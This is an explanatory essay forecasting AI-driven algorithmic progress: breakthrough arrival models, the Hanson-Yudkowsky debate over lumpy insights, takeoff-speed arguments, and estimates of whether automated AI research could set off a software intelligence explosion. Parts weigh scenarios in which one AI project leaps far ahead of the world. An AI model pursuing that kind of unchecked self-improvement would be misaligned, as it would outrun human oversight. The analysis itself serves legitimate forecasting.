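The published successes don't show how often AI searches for better algorithms fail. If an AI system tried a thousand famous problems and solved ten, a list of the ten would look the same as if it had tried only those. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Those records would supply the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a base rate for AI-run algorithm research.

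## Whether more research effort brings breakthroughs sooner

The historical rate of about 3 percent per algorithm family per year reflects the effort of human researchers. AI systems could multiply that effort, so forecasters need to know how the rate changes with effort. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of their searches fail, so for now forecasters have to rely on simple models and experience with human research.

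### A simple arrival model

Suppose breakthroughs on a problem come at random, r times a year on average, and that multiplying effort by k raises the rate to r × k^a. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, ten times the effort brings breakthroughs ten times as often. If a is 0.5, it brings them √10, or about 3.2, times as often. The chance of at least one breakthrough within t years is

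1 − e^(−r × k^a × t).

For r = 3 percent, k = 10 and a = 1, the new rate is 0.3 breakthroughs a year, or 0.3/365 a day. The chance of going 365 days without a breakthrough is about 74 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 26 percent. The table shows the chance of a breakthrough within a year and the average wait for three values of a.

| Research effort | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
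| As in the past | 3%, 33 years | 3%, 33 years | 3%, 33 years |
| 10 times as much | 5%, 19 years | 9%, 11 years | 26%, 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 16%, 6 years | 61%, 13 months | almost 100%, 12 days |

The more effort grows, the more the forecast depends on a. With a thousand times the effort, the average wait could be 12 days or six years. If a is 0.5, that increase would raise the yearly chance of a transformative gain in any one family from the past rate of about 0.3 percent to 9 percent, so such gains would still be uncommon.

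If a is less than 1, spreading effort over many problems produces more breakthroughs than concentrating it. With a = 0.5, 113 teams working on 113 different problems have a combined rate of 113r, while the same teams working on one problem have a rate of about 11r. A company that wants a better way to train neural networks can't gain much from spreading its effort this way, because a breakthrough on another problem, such as a faster sorting method, wouldn't help it.

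Nobody seems to have measured *a* for algorithm research. Grace notes that effort is harder to measure than results. Even if a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it, or how many of its ideas come from other programmers. A crude comparison over time doesn't work either. Computer science had far more researchers in the 2010s than in the 1970s, yet the share of algorithm families that improved in a decade fell from about a third to 7 percent. Taken literally, that would make *a* negative, but a likelier explanation is that many of the available improvements had already been made.

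### When the ideas run out

The simple model puts no limit on the number of breakthroughs. With a thousand times the effort and a = 1, it predicts 30 improvements a year in every family, indefinitely. But comparison sorting has almost no room left for improvement, however many researchers work on it.

A better model has a fixed stock of ideas. Suppose a family has three undiscovered improvements, each with a 1 percent chance of being found in a year. The total rate starts at 3 percent, as before. At the old level of effort, finding all three takes 183 years on average. If more effort raises the rate of finding each one a thousandfold, the average falls to about 67 days, after which there are no improvements left to find.

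So the same increase in effort can cause a burst of discoveries without any lasting acceleration, and extrapolating from those 67 days would give a badly wrong forecast. A forecaster also rarely knows which problems still have improvements to be found. By Liu's count, 64 percent of textbook families already have an asymptotically optimal algorithm, so the chance of an asymptotic improvement in a randomly chosen family is at most 36 percent, regardless of effort.

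### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Extra researchers also repeat each other's work. Suppose a problem has 20 promising approaches, only one of which would work, and each researcher picks one at random. With two researchers, the chance that somebody picks the right approach is about 10 percent. With 20 it is 64 percent, and with 200 it is almost 100 percent. The first tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success more than sixfold, but the second raises it by only about half.

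If the 20 researchers divided the approaches among themselves, they would be certain to try the right one. AI agents that share a record of what they have tried could divide the work better than scattered human teams. But copies of one model may favour the same approaches. If all 20 copies choose among the same three, and the right one is equally likely to be any of the 20 approaches, the chance of success is at most 15 percent.

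Returns also diminish because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws, in which a new idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The hundredth draw has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record, and the ten-thousandth has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On average, 100 draws produce 5.2 records and 10,000 produce only 9.8.

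More research effort can also make the record gains larger. If the chance that an idea gives at least an x-fold gain is 1/x², the best gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of ideas tried. Trying a hundred times as many ideas then makes the best gain about ten times larger. If very large gains are rarer than this, extra effort helps less.

In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists looked for this effect in real industries. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept adding researchers. This doesn't give a value of a for algorithms, but it shows that progress can be steady while the effort it requires rises steeply.

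Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggests that part of the problem lies with people and institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One of the examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. (Kasparov was also reading the team's online discussions, which Yudkowsky acknowledges weakens the evidence.)

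The team's members could exchange ideas only in writing. AI systems could copy a skill or a half-finished analysis directly from one to another, and wouldn't need decades of schooling. Yudkowsky also blames scientific bureaucracy and competition for status, but describes these as guesses from outside the sociology of science. Another explanation in the same paper, that each discovery builds on the last, would limit AI as well, because extra researchers would have to wait for the earlier discovery.

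AI systems that think faster could shorten that wait. A researcher running at ten times the speed does ten years of work in one, which multiplies the rate of breakthroughs by ten whatever the value of a. With a = 0.5, a thousand times the effort gives a 61 percent chance of a breakthrough within a year, while a hundred times the effort from systems that also work ten times faster gives 95 percent. The advantage disappears if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, as they often do in AI training.

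### Stalled problems in autumn 2026

A long stall is weak evidence that no better algorithm exists. By early 2026, the exponent of matrix multiplication had barely moved in 36 years, and a forecaster could easily have concluded that researchers had run out of ideas for lowering it. In about two months that autumn, AI systems lowered it sharply and ended long stalls on four other problems: the Fourier transform, 3-SAT, L = BPL and counting pairings within a single group.

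These five results can't give a reliable estimate of a until the companies publish their failures, because the estimate depends on how many problems they tried. At 3 percent a year, a problem has about a 0.5 percent chance of a breakthrough in two months. If the companies tried 100 such problems, the old rate would have given half a breakthrough, so five would be a tenfold increase. With a thousand times the usual effort, that implies a = 0.33. If they tried 1,000 problems, the old rate would have given five breakthroughs, so there would be no increase. At the lower rate of the 2010s, 0.7 percent a year, the increase would be 43-fold for 100 problems and about fourfold for 1,000.

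It is also unclear how much effort the result took. The 14 million tokens behind the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm are about as many as one person would speak in seven months of talking 40 hours a week. Even allowing for many failed searches, the model's approach may have mattered more than the amount of work it did.

A problem can be famous for decades while few people seriously look for the surprising answer, and this neglect probably left some breakthroughs undiscovered. For example, researchers who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis had little reason to spend years trying to refute it. AI systems can try both to prove and to refute a conjecture with little effort, which could produce many such results at once.

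Some of that backlog is already gone because OpenAI's lower bounds leave little or no room for further asymptotic gains in matrix multiplication or, in the computational model used in the proof, the Fourier transform. All five problems also have proofs that a computer can check, unlike training a neural network with less compute. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether training algorithms are close to their limit, or how quickly AI could improve them.

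### A few deep insights or many small ones

Even a good estimate of the rate wouldn't show how much each breakthrough is worth. People who study AI have long disagreed about whether progress towards general intelligence is lumpy, meaning that a few large insights provide most of the gain. Robin Hanson, an economist who studies innovation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008 while arguing about how quickly an AI could improve itself.

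According to Hanson (2011) in *Debating Yudkowsky*, the main question is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If one team found a very powerful insight, its AI might use it to find the next before competitors caught up. Advantages that every AI team has, such as fast chips and editable code, wouldn't put one team ahead.

Yudkowsky's most important evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share most of their brain structure, yet only humans built a technological civilization. Evolution also took much longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small improvement in brain design can have enormous effects, and that an engineer who could build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* would probably not need long to build one like ours.

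Hanson replies that humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture, which language and free hands made easier to share. Culture brings little benefit until a species is good enough at passing it on, and a great deal afterwards, so no large change in brain design is needed to explain the difference. This explanation is plausible, though it still implies that a small change in ability had a very large effect. Under either explanation, a comparison of brains doesn't show that an equally powerful improvement to AI training remains to be found.

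Hanson's case starts from research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so Hanson expects it to need especially many such improvements. Hanson also argued in 2011 that most AI successes came from cheaper hardware and combining many small contributions, and that a system's knowledge mattered more than its architecture.

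Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity*. If half a dozen insights provided most of AI progress, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good at AI programming as anyone else. But programmers need years of experience, which suggests that many small insights matter.

Yudkowsky answered with a new finding by the biologist H. Allen Orr that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, small mutations are the most common, but the largest fifth provide about 52 percent of the total effect. If innovations followed the same pattern, most would be small, as Hanson argued, but a few would still matter a great deal, as Yudkowsky argued.

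The history of language models partly supports both sides. According to MIT FutureTech, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule brought most of the efficiency gain. That makes progress look lumpy, although the gain from both grew gradually with compute. But in Patel and Han's small training runs, better training text helped more than better training recipes, which fits Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture.

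Dario Amodei has described both small, 1.2-fold improvements and large, tenfold ones at leading companies. It takes about 13 of the small ones to match one large one, so the small ones contribute more in total if companies find more than 13 of them for every large one. Amodei didn't say how many of each kind companies find.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations. But citations are an imperfect measure, since a method that makes training ten times cheaper might not get ten times the citations of one that makes it 10 percent cheaper.

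Hanson (2023) argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* that one project could leap far ahead of the world only if three rare things happened together. The advance would have to come in one very large step, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret for a long time. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would also progress quickly. If they always did, the chance would be one in a hundred.

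### Competition and overdue ideas

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that large jumps are rare on tasks that many people already compete to improve. A new technology usually works badly at first. As it gets better, more people invest in it, so by the time it matters, an industry has formed around it.

The arrival model helps explain this. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one in 2000, and gains 40 percent on it every year because computers get faster and inputs get larger. If somebody tests the new method every year, users switch in 2001 and gain 40 percent. If nobody tries it until 2020, users gain a factor of about 840 at once. On this view, multiplying research effort makes progress faster and smoother, because fewer good ideas go untried long after they have overtaken existing methods.

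The record of past technologies is broadly consistent with this. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem rare on measures people care about. It leaves out cases where a measure starts from zero. For instance, the number of Xootr scooters rose from zero to one when the company built its first, which would count as an infinitely large jump. An entirely new kind of AI would also start from zero on a measure specific to that kind, but not on measures of what AI can do for people.

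Matrix multiplication is a partial counterexample to Christiano's argument. Many strong researchers had worked on this famous problem, yet the exponent fell more than 20 times as far in autumn 2026 as in the previous 36 years. But the new algorithms are useless in practice, so no company had a commercial reason to find them earlier. Christiano's argument is stronger for the cost of training AI, where a 10 percent saving is worth a lot of money.

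Critics also say that "crowded" is hard to define in advance. If a small group succeeded with an unusual technology, a defender of the argument could say that AI was crowded but that technology was not. No result would then count against the argument, so it couldn't be used to predict much.

Yudkowsky has a different objection, which Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Progress that looks smooth on a graph chosen afterwards may not look smooth to people at the time. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After six years it is 73, which still seems unimpressive, and a year later it is 219. Nearly all the practical effects arrive in one year, although the growth rate is constant. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

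### A new and far more efficient paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, expects a larger jump than any in the history of neural networks. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain must use a learning method that nobody has discovered yet. The brain's basic design has to fit in the genome, and that same design can learn farming, physics or how to run a company. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics processor could be enough to train and run a human-level AI that uses this method.

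Byrnes expects such a system to look useless for a long time. Language models become useful early because they start by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding from nothing, and most of the research would come before it did anything impressive. Byrnes estimates that getting from there to superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time.

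Byrnes argues that a valuable new paradigm could still be undiscovered. He agrees with Christiano that such overdue breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also points out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved it with Claude's help 17 months after the essay, which supports the point that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But the proof also makes it harder to believe Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like software libraries and search engines. If language models can find such answers, more research effort could bring the new paradigm sooner.

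The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed reply, in a comment on the essay. He argues that before anyone has the complete method, somebody will have a worse version that needs far more compute. Companies could combine that version with language models and run it in large data centres. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick progress, since the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years to develop.

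Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes cites it as a system that took a long time to reach a skilled human level and then passed it with little extra work. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to far above the best players took 30 to 300 times as much compute. Finding 300 times as much compute would take a company years if the first brain-like system already needed the largest data centre in the world, but only an afternoon if it needed one gaming processor. The speed of the change therefore depends mainly on how much compute the first working version needs, which nobody knows.

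Another reader argues that evolution can keep a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain must have developed through many steps that were each useful. On this view, there were perhaps 20 different innovations, and engineers might have to find them one by one. Someone else replies that engineers don't have to follow the same order. The steam engine also developed in small steps, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

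In a later work, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models added up to less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026. If researchers usually get close to the limit of a new approach this quickly, they could do the same with a better approach. Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence. The estimate also excludes better data, which Byrnes thinks matters a lot for language models but would matter little for a brain-like system.

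Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about whether such an approach is likely to appear soon. One notes that several rival designs have matched the Transformer without substantially beating it, which may mean they all face the same limit. Another replies that the limit may come from the general approach these designs share. A third doubts that neuroscientists, who have studied the brain for a long time, are about to find its main algorithm.

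The best argument for expecting a breakthrough sooner is that the necessary experiments are getting cheaper. One commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. A $3 million budget would pay for 15 full-scale attempts at the 2025 price and 100 at the 2030 price. In the arrival model, k would rise nearly sevenfold without more money or researchers. The commenter thinks cheap compute and higher investment alone justify at most about a 25 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years, and that progress in language models raises that chance.

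## Whether gains in AI efficiency could feed on themselves

The fast Fourier transform made some computations thousands of times faster, which gave geologists and astronomers their results sooner but did not speed up the work of designing algorithms. A gain in AI efficiency could speed up further research once AI systems do that research, because the same chips could then run more AI researchers. This already happens in a weak form, since AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models and found a way to train them slightly faster.

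*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which a larger AI workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Whether each cycle is faster than the last depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a small example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes three times as many papers, and the one after that three times as many again. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce grows.

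Now suppose each doubling of efficiency takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two systems write the next three papers in six weeks, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where the number of papers needed doubles each time. The workforce then grows as fast as the difficulty, so every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

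Whether gains in AI efficiency could feed on themselves depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. This factor is less than 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates, whereas progress slows when r is below 1.

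But it may fade slowly. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together still make AI about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### What a single tenfold jump would do

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, who would need ten months to double the efficiency of its AI. Its chips could run AI systems that do as much research as those 100 people. A breakthrough then lets the systems run on a tenth of the compute, so the same chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, and the AI systems take over the research. If the next doubling is as hard as it was before the breakthrough, it now takes one month. The table shows what happens next for two values of the returns.

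| Doubling after the breakthrough | AI workforce, in human researchers | Time with returns of 0.5 | Time with returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1 month | 30 days |
| 2nd | 2,000 | 2 months | 21 days |
| 3rd | 4,000 | 4 months | 15 days |
| 4th | 8,000 | 8 months | 11 days |
| 5th | 16,000 | 16 months | 8 days |

With returns of 0.5, the company gets the tenfold gain and a burst of faster progress, but by the fifth doubling, 16,000 AI researchers are progressing more slowly than the 100 people did. With returns of 2, the breakthrough starts an acceleration that continues without another lucky discovery.

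If we extend the last column forever, the doublings take less than three and a half months in total, after which efficiency would be infinite. That is impossible, so the formula must stop working at some point. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes an earlier, similar curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date. Such a curve can describe an acceleration correctly for a while and still be useless for predicting where it ends.

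### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns from past human research by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in effort. The best data Eth and Davidson found were for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, where Epoch AI estimated returns of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by counting how many people published papers in the field, without adjusting for their skill or computing power.

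Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that training efficiency leaves out. Improvements made after the main training run might double the returns, and so might new capabilities. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4 for the returns. But past researchers had more hardware every year, and holding hardware constant reduces the range to about 0.5 to 2, the two values in the table above. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if AI could do all AI research and hardware then stayed constant.

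### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, goes on to ask how large the acceleration would be. In the scenario they simulate, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing hardware stays fixed. The simulation draws its main inputs at random from these ranges:

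| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in training efficiency before a limit | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Doublings in pace if the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the simulation, there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to hardware, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of software progress.

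Most of this result comes from the immediate speed-up. If software progress kept its new pace for a year without accelerating, a speed-up above sixfold would produce more than three years of progress, and one above 20-fold would produce more than ten. Under the paper's range of speed-ups, the chances of these are 60 and 17 percent, close to the simulation's 57 and 18 percent. Acceleration matters much more over short periods. In the simulation, the chance of three years' progress within four months is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent at a constant pace.

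The middle value of 1.2 for the returns comes from several rough corrections. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4 to account for new capabilities and later-stage improvements. They cut this to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software improves. A modest change to any of these corrections would move the result across the threshold.

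A single jump might also matter little in this model. In the company example, the breakthrough left the next doubling as hard as before. Forethought instead assumes that every gain, including a lucky one, makes further gains harder to find, so a tenfold jump moves AI further along the path it was already on. The jump changes the time per doubling by a factor of 10^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the last input in the table. With the middle values, the factor is 0.89, so an 11-day doubling time would fall to 10 days. With returns of 3.6 it would fall to 7 days, and with returns of 0.4 it would rise to 32.

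### Why capability and efficiency have to improve together

These models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli considers this implausible, because no number of first-year students would do better research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks).

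If only efficiency improves, the work that people still have to do limits how productive research can become. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project and people have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how tasks combine, even unlimited AI labour could make research at most about six times as productive as with people alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

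If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, computing power becomes the limit. Suppose a company has 100 people and enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. Automating extra tasks spreads the same chips over more work, so total research cannot exceed that of 1,100 people.

Tadepalli estimates returns for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The capability estimate uses tests by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, to measure the task length, in human working time, at which AI fails half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people, and attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software. This gives returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation uses 96 test tasks to represent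 all of AI research, so the estimate is too high if real research has more long tasks than the tests do.

For efficiency, the returns are 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's figures imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubles only slightly more often than research effort does. The returns for capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

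Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The pace of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency gains in training, from 1.57-fold to tenfold a year, would put the returns between 0.5 and 2.7. But Tadepalli is mainly concerned with the cost of running AI, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training it.

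In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The feedback loop therefore seems too weak to sustain acceleration at present, although the gain per point has been rising.

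### Experiments need hardware

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which use scarce chips. If a company had millions of automated researchers but could run only as many experiments as before, it would face a compute bottleneck. The bottleneck would be less serious if extra thought could replace some experiments, for example by helping the researchers choose better ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers' labour can replace each other, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing per researcher. In the simplest version of the model,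 a 1 percent rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of computing went with 2.58 percent more computing per researcher, so a bottleneck looks unlikely.

The other version accounts for the growth of AI models. If only experiments close to the size of the best models are informative, each useful experiment takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu's estimate then falls from 2.58 to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

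The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, most of them without direct figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is the main input in the version that indicates a bottleneck.

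Something between these extremes is also possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula for inputs that only partly replace each other. If computing and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, one version of the formula gives the pace of progress as

(½ × computing^−0.2 + ½ × labour^−0.2)^−5.

If computing stays at 1 and labour rises to 900, progress becomes about ten times as fast. Even unlimited labour can't make it more than 32 times as fast. A bottleneck this strong would rule out endless acceleration, but a company at that limit would still make a year's progress in about eleven days.

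A direct experiment would be more informative than records of past spending. According to a summary, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. The summary also gives an estimate that accounting for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1.

### Gains that appear only at scale

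*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides advances in AI into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a company uses a lot of computing. Josephson's team tested several advances on a small language model with 165 million weights, and three compute-independent ones together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. From published results, the team estimated the gain from the Transformer at 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

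If the best ideas look useless in small tests, AI researchers with fixed hardware would have trouble finding them. Multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs, is a better example of such an idea than the Transformer. It had little effect on small models, where memory was plentiful, and became important in large ones. The Transformer is a poor example because its advantage was already growing with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, so a series of such runs would have revealed it.

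Even when researchers can identify a good idea with little compute, they may need more hardware to benefit from it. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that people who model an intelligence explosion credit researchers with gains that partly came from training ever larger AI systems. If hardware stopped growing, those gains would stop too. In Forethought's reworking of Gundlach and colleagues' results, efficiency doubled a little more than half as often without growth in compute, which would cut the returns by almost half.

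Davidson and Houlden's correction for fixed hardware is nearly the same size. They replaced a nine-month doubling time for image recognition with a 16-month one from a method that holds performance fixed. This change alone lowers the original estimate of returns from 1.4 to about 0.8.

Ho also uses a higher estimate of software progress than some of these models do, which would raise the returns. Weighing both corrections, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15 percent.

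### Time to train new models

A large training run can take several months, and a company can't use most improvements to its training methods until it has trained a new model. With the middle values in Forethought's simulation, software would at first double every 11 days, or about five times during a two-month training run. The new model would therefore be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

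Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain split into a threefold shorter run and a tenfold gain in effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, then any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit into eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable, so progress accelerates less.

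When Davidson and Houlden added this effect to their simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year changed by only about one percentage point. In their model, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and shorter training raises this to six. The result depends on being able to shorten training indefinitely. If some part of training, such as a safety test or an experiment in the physical world, had a fixed minimum length, it would limit how often a company could produce a new model.

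### Ways around the bottleneck

Better small-scale tests are one possible way around the shortage of hardware. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result.

Whitfill and Wu's model shows a limit to this feedback. If a company learns to draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that gain comes only once. To keep progress accelerating against a strict bottleneck, the company would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller experiments.

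The same problem arises when better algorithms let experiments use less compute. A tenfold efficiency gain lets a company run ten times as many experiments on models as capable as its current ones. But if the company uses the gain to train a more capable model, it may need equally capable models in its experiments, in which case it can run only as many as before. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its models at the same capability and using every gain for research.

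Improving data might require fewer large experiments. Ho suggests that AI systems could improve themselves by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. However, the benefit of better data could also depend on scale, and nobody has measured how large that benefit could get with fixed hardware.

Companies can also make a finished model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits or sending easy questions to a smaller model. This lets them run more AI workers without a long training run. Davidson and Houlden estimate returns of 1 to 2 when they count only these savings. But the extra AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and in Tadepalli's model they would eventually run out of tasks that AI can do.

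### What classical algorithms add

Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates of returns for classical problems, which are 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. So human researchers can keep ahead of rising difficulty for long periods in some fields and fall behind in others. None of these programs lowered the cost of employing its own developers, so the figures measure how quickly ideas get harder to find but don't test the feedback loop.

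For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson suggest returns of about 4. They divide the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey (28 percent a year) by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7 percent a year). But 28 percent is the rate for inputs of a billion items. For a million items the rate is 15 percent, which gives returns of about 2, and for 1,000 items it is 6 percent, which gives about 0.9. So the same research history can give returns above or below the threshold, depending on the input size. Programming jobs are also a poor measure of research effort, since most programmers don't design algorithms.

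The history of classical algorithms supports the concern about fixed hardware. Fichte and colleagues compared old and new satisfiability solvers and found that the new ones had a much smaller lead on a 1999 computer than on a 2019 one. If computers had stopped improving in 1999, the ideas behind the new solvers would have helped much less, though developers might have found other ideas that suited the old machines.

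The history of classical algorithms also gives a reason to doubt that returns decline smoothly. Forethought assumes returns fall by the same amount with every doubling until software reaches its limit. In many classical problems, researchers made a few large gains and then had almost nothing left to find. For example, algorithms for the largest-sum problem reached their limit within about five years. A forecaster who estimated returns during those years would have expected rapid progress to continue.

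Mathematicians can prove limits like these because they can state exactly what a sorting or summing program must do. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a neural network, and Forethought's guesses for the remaining gain range from a million times to ten million billion times.
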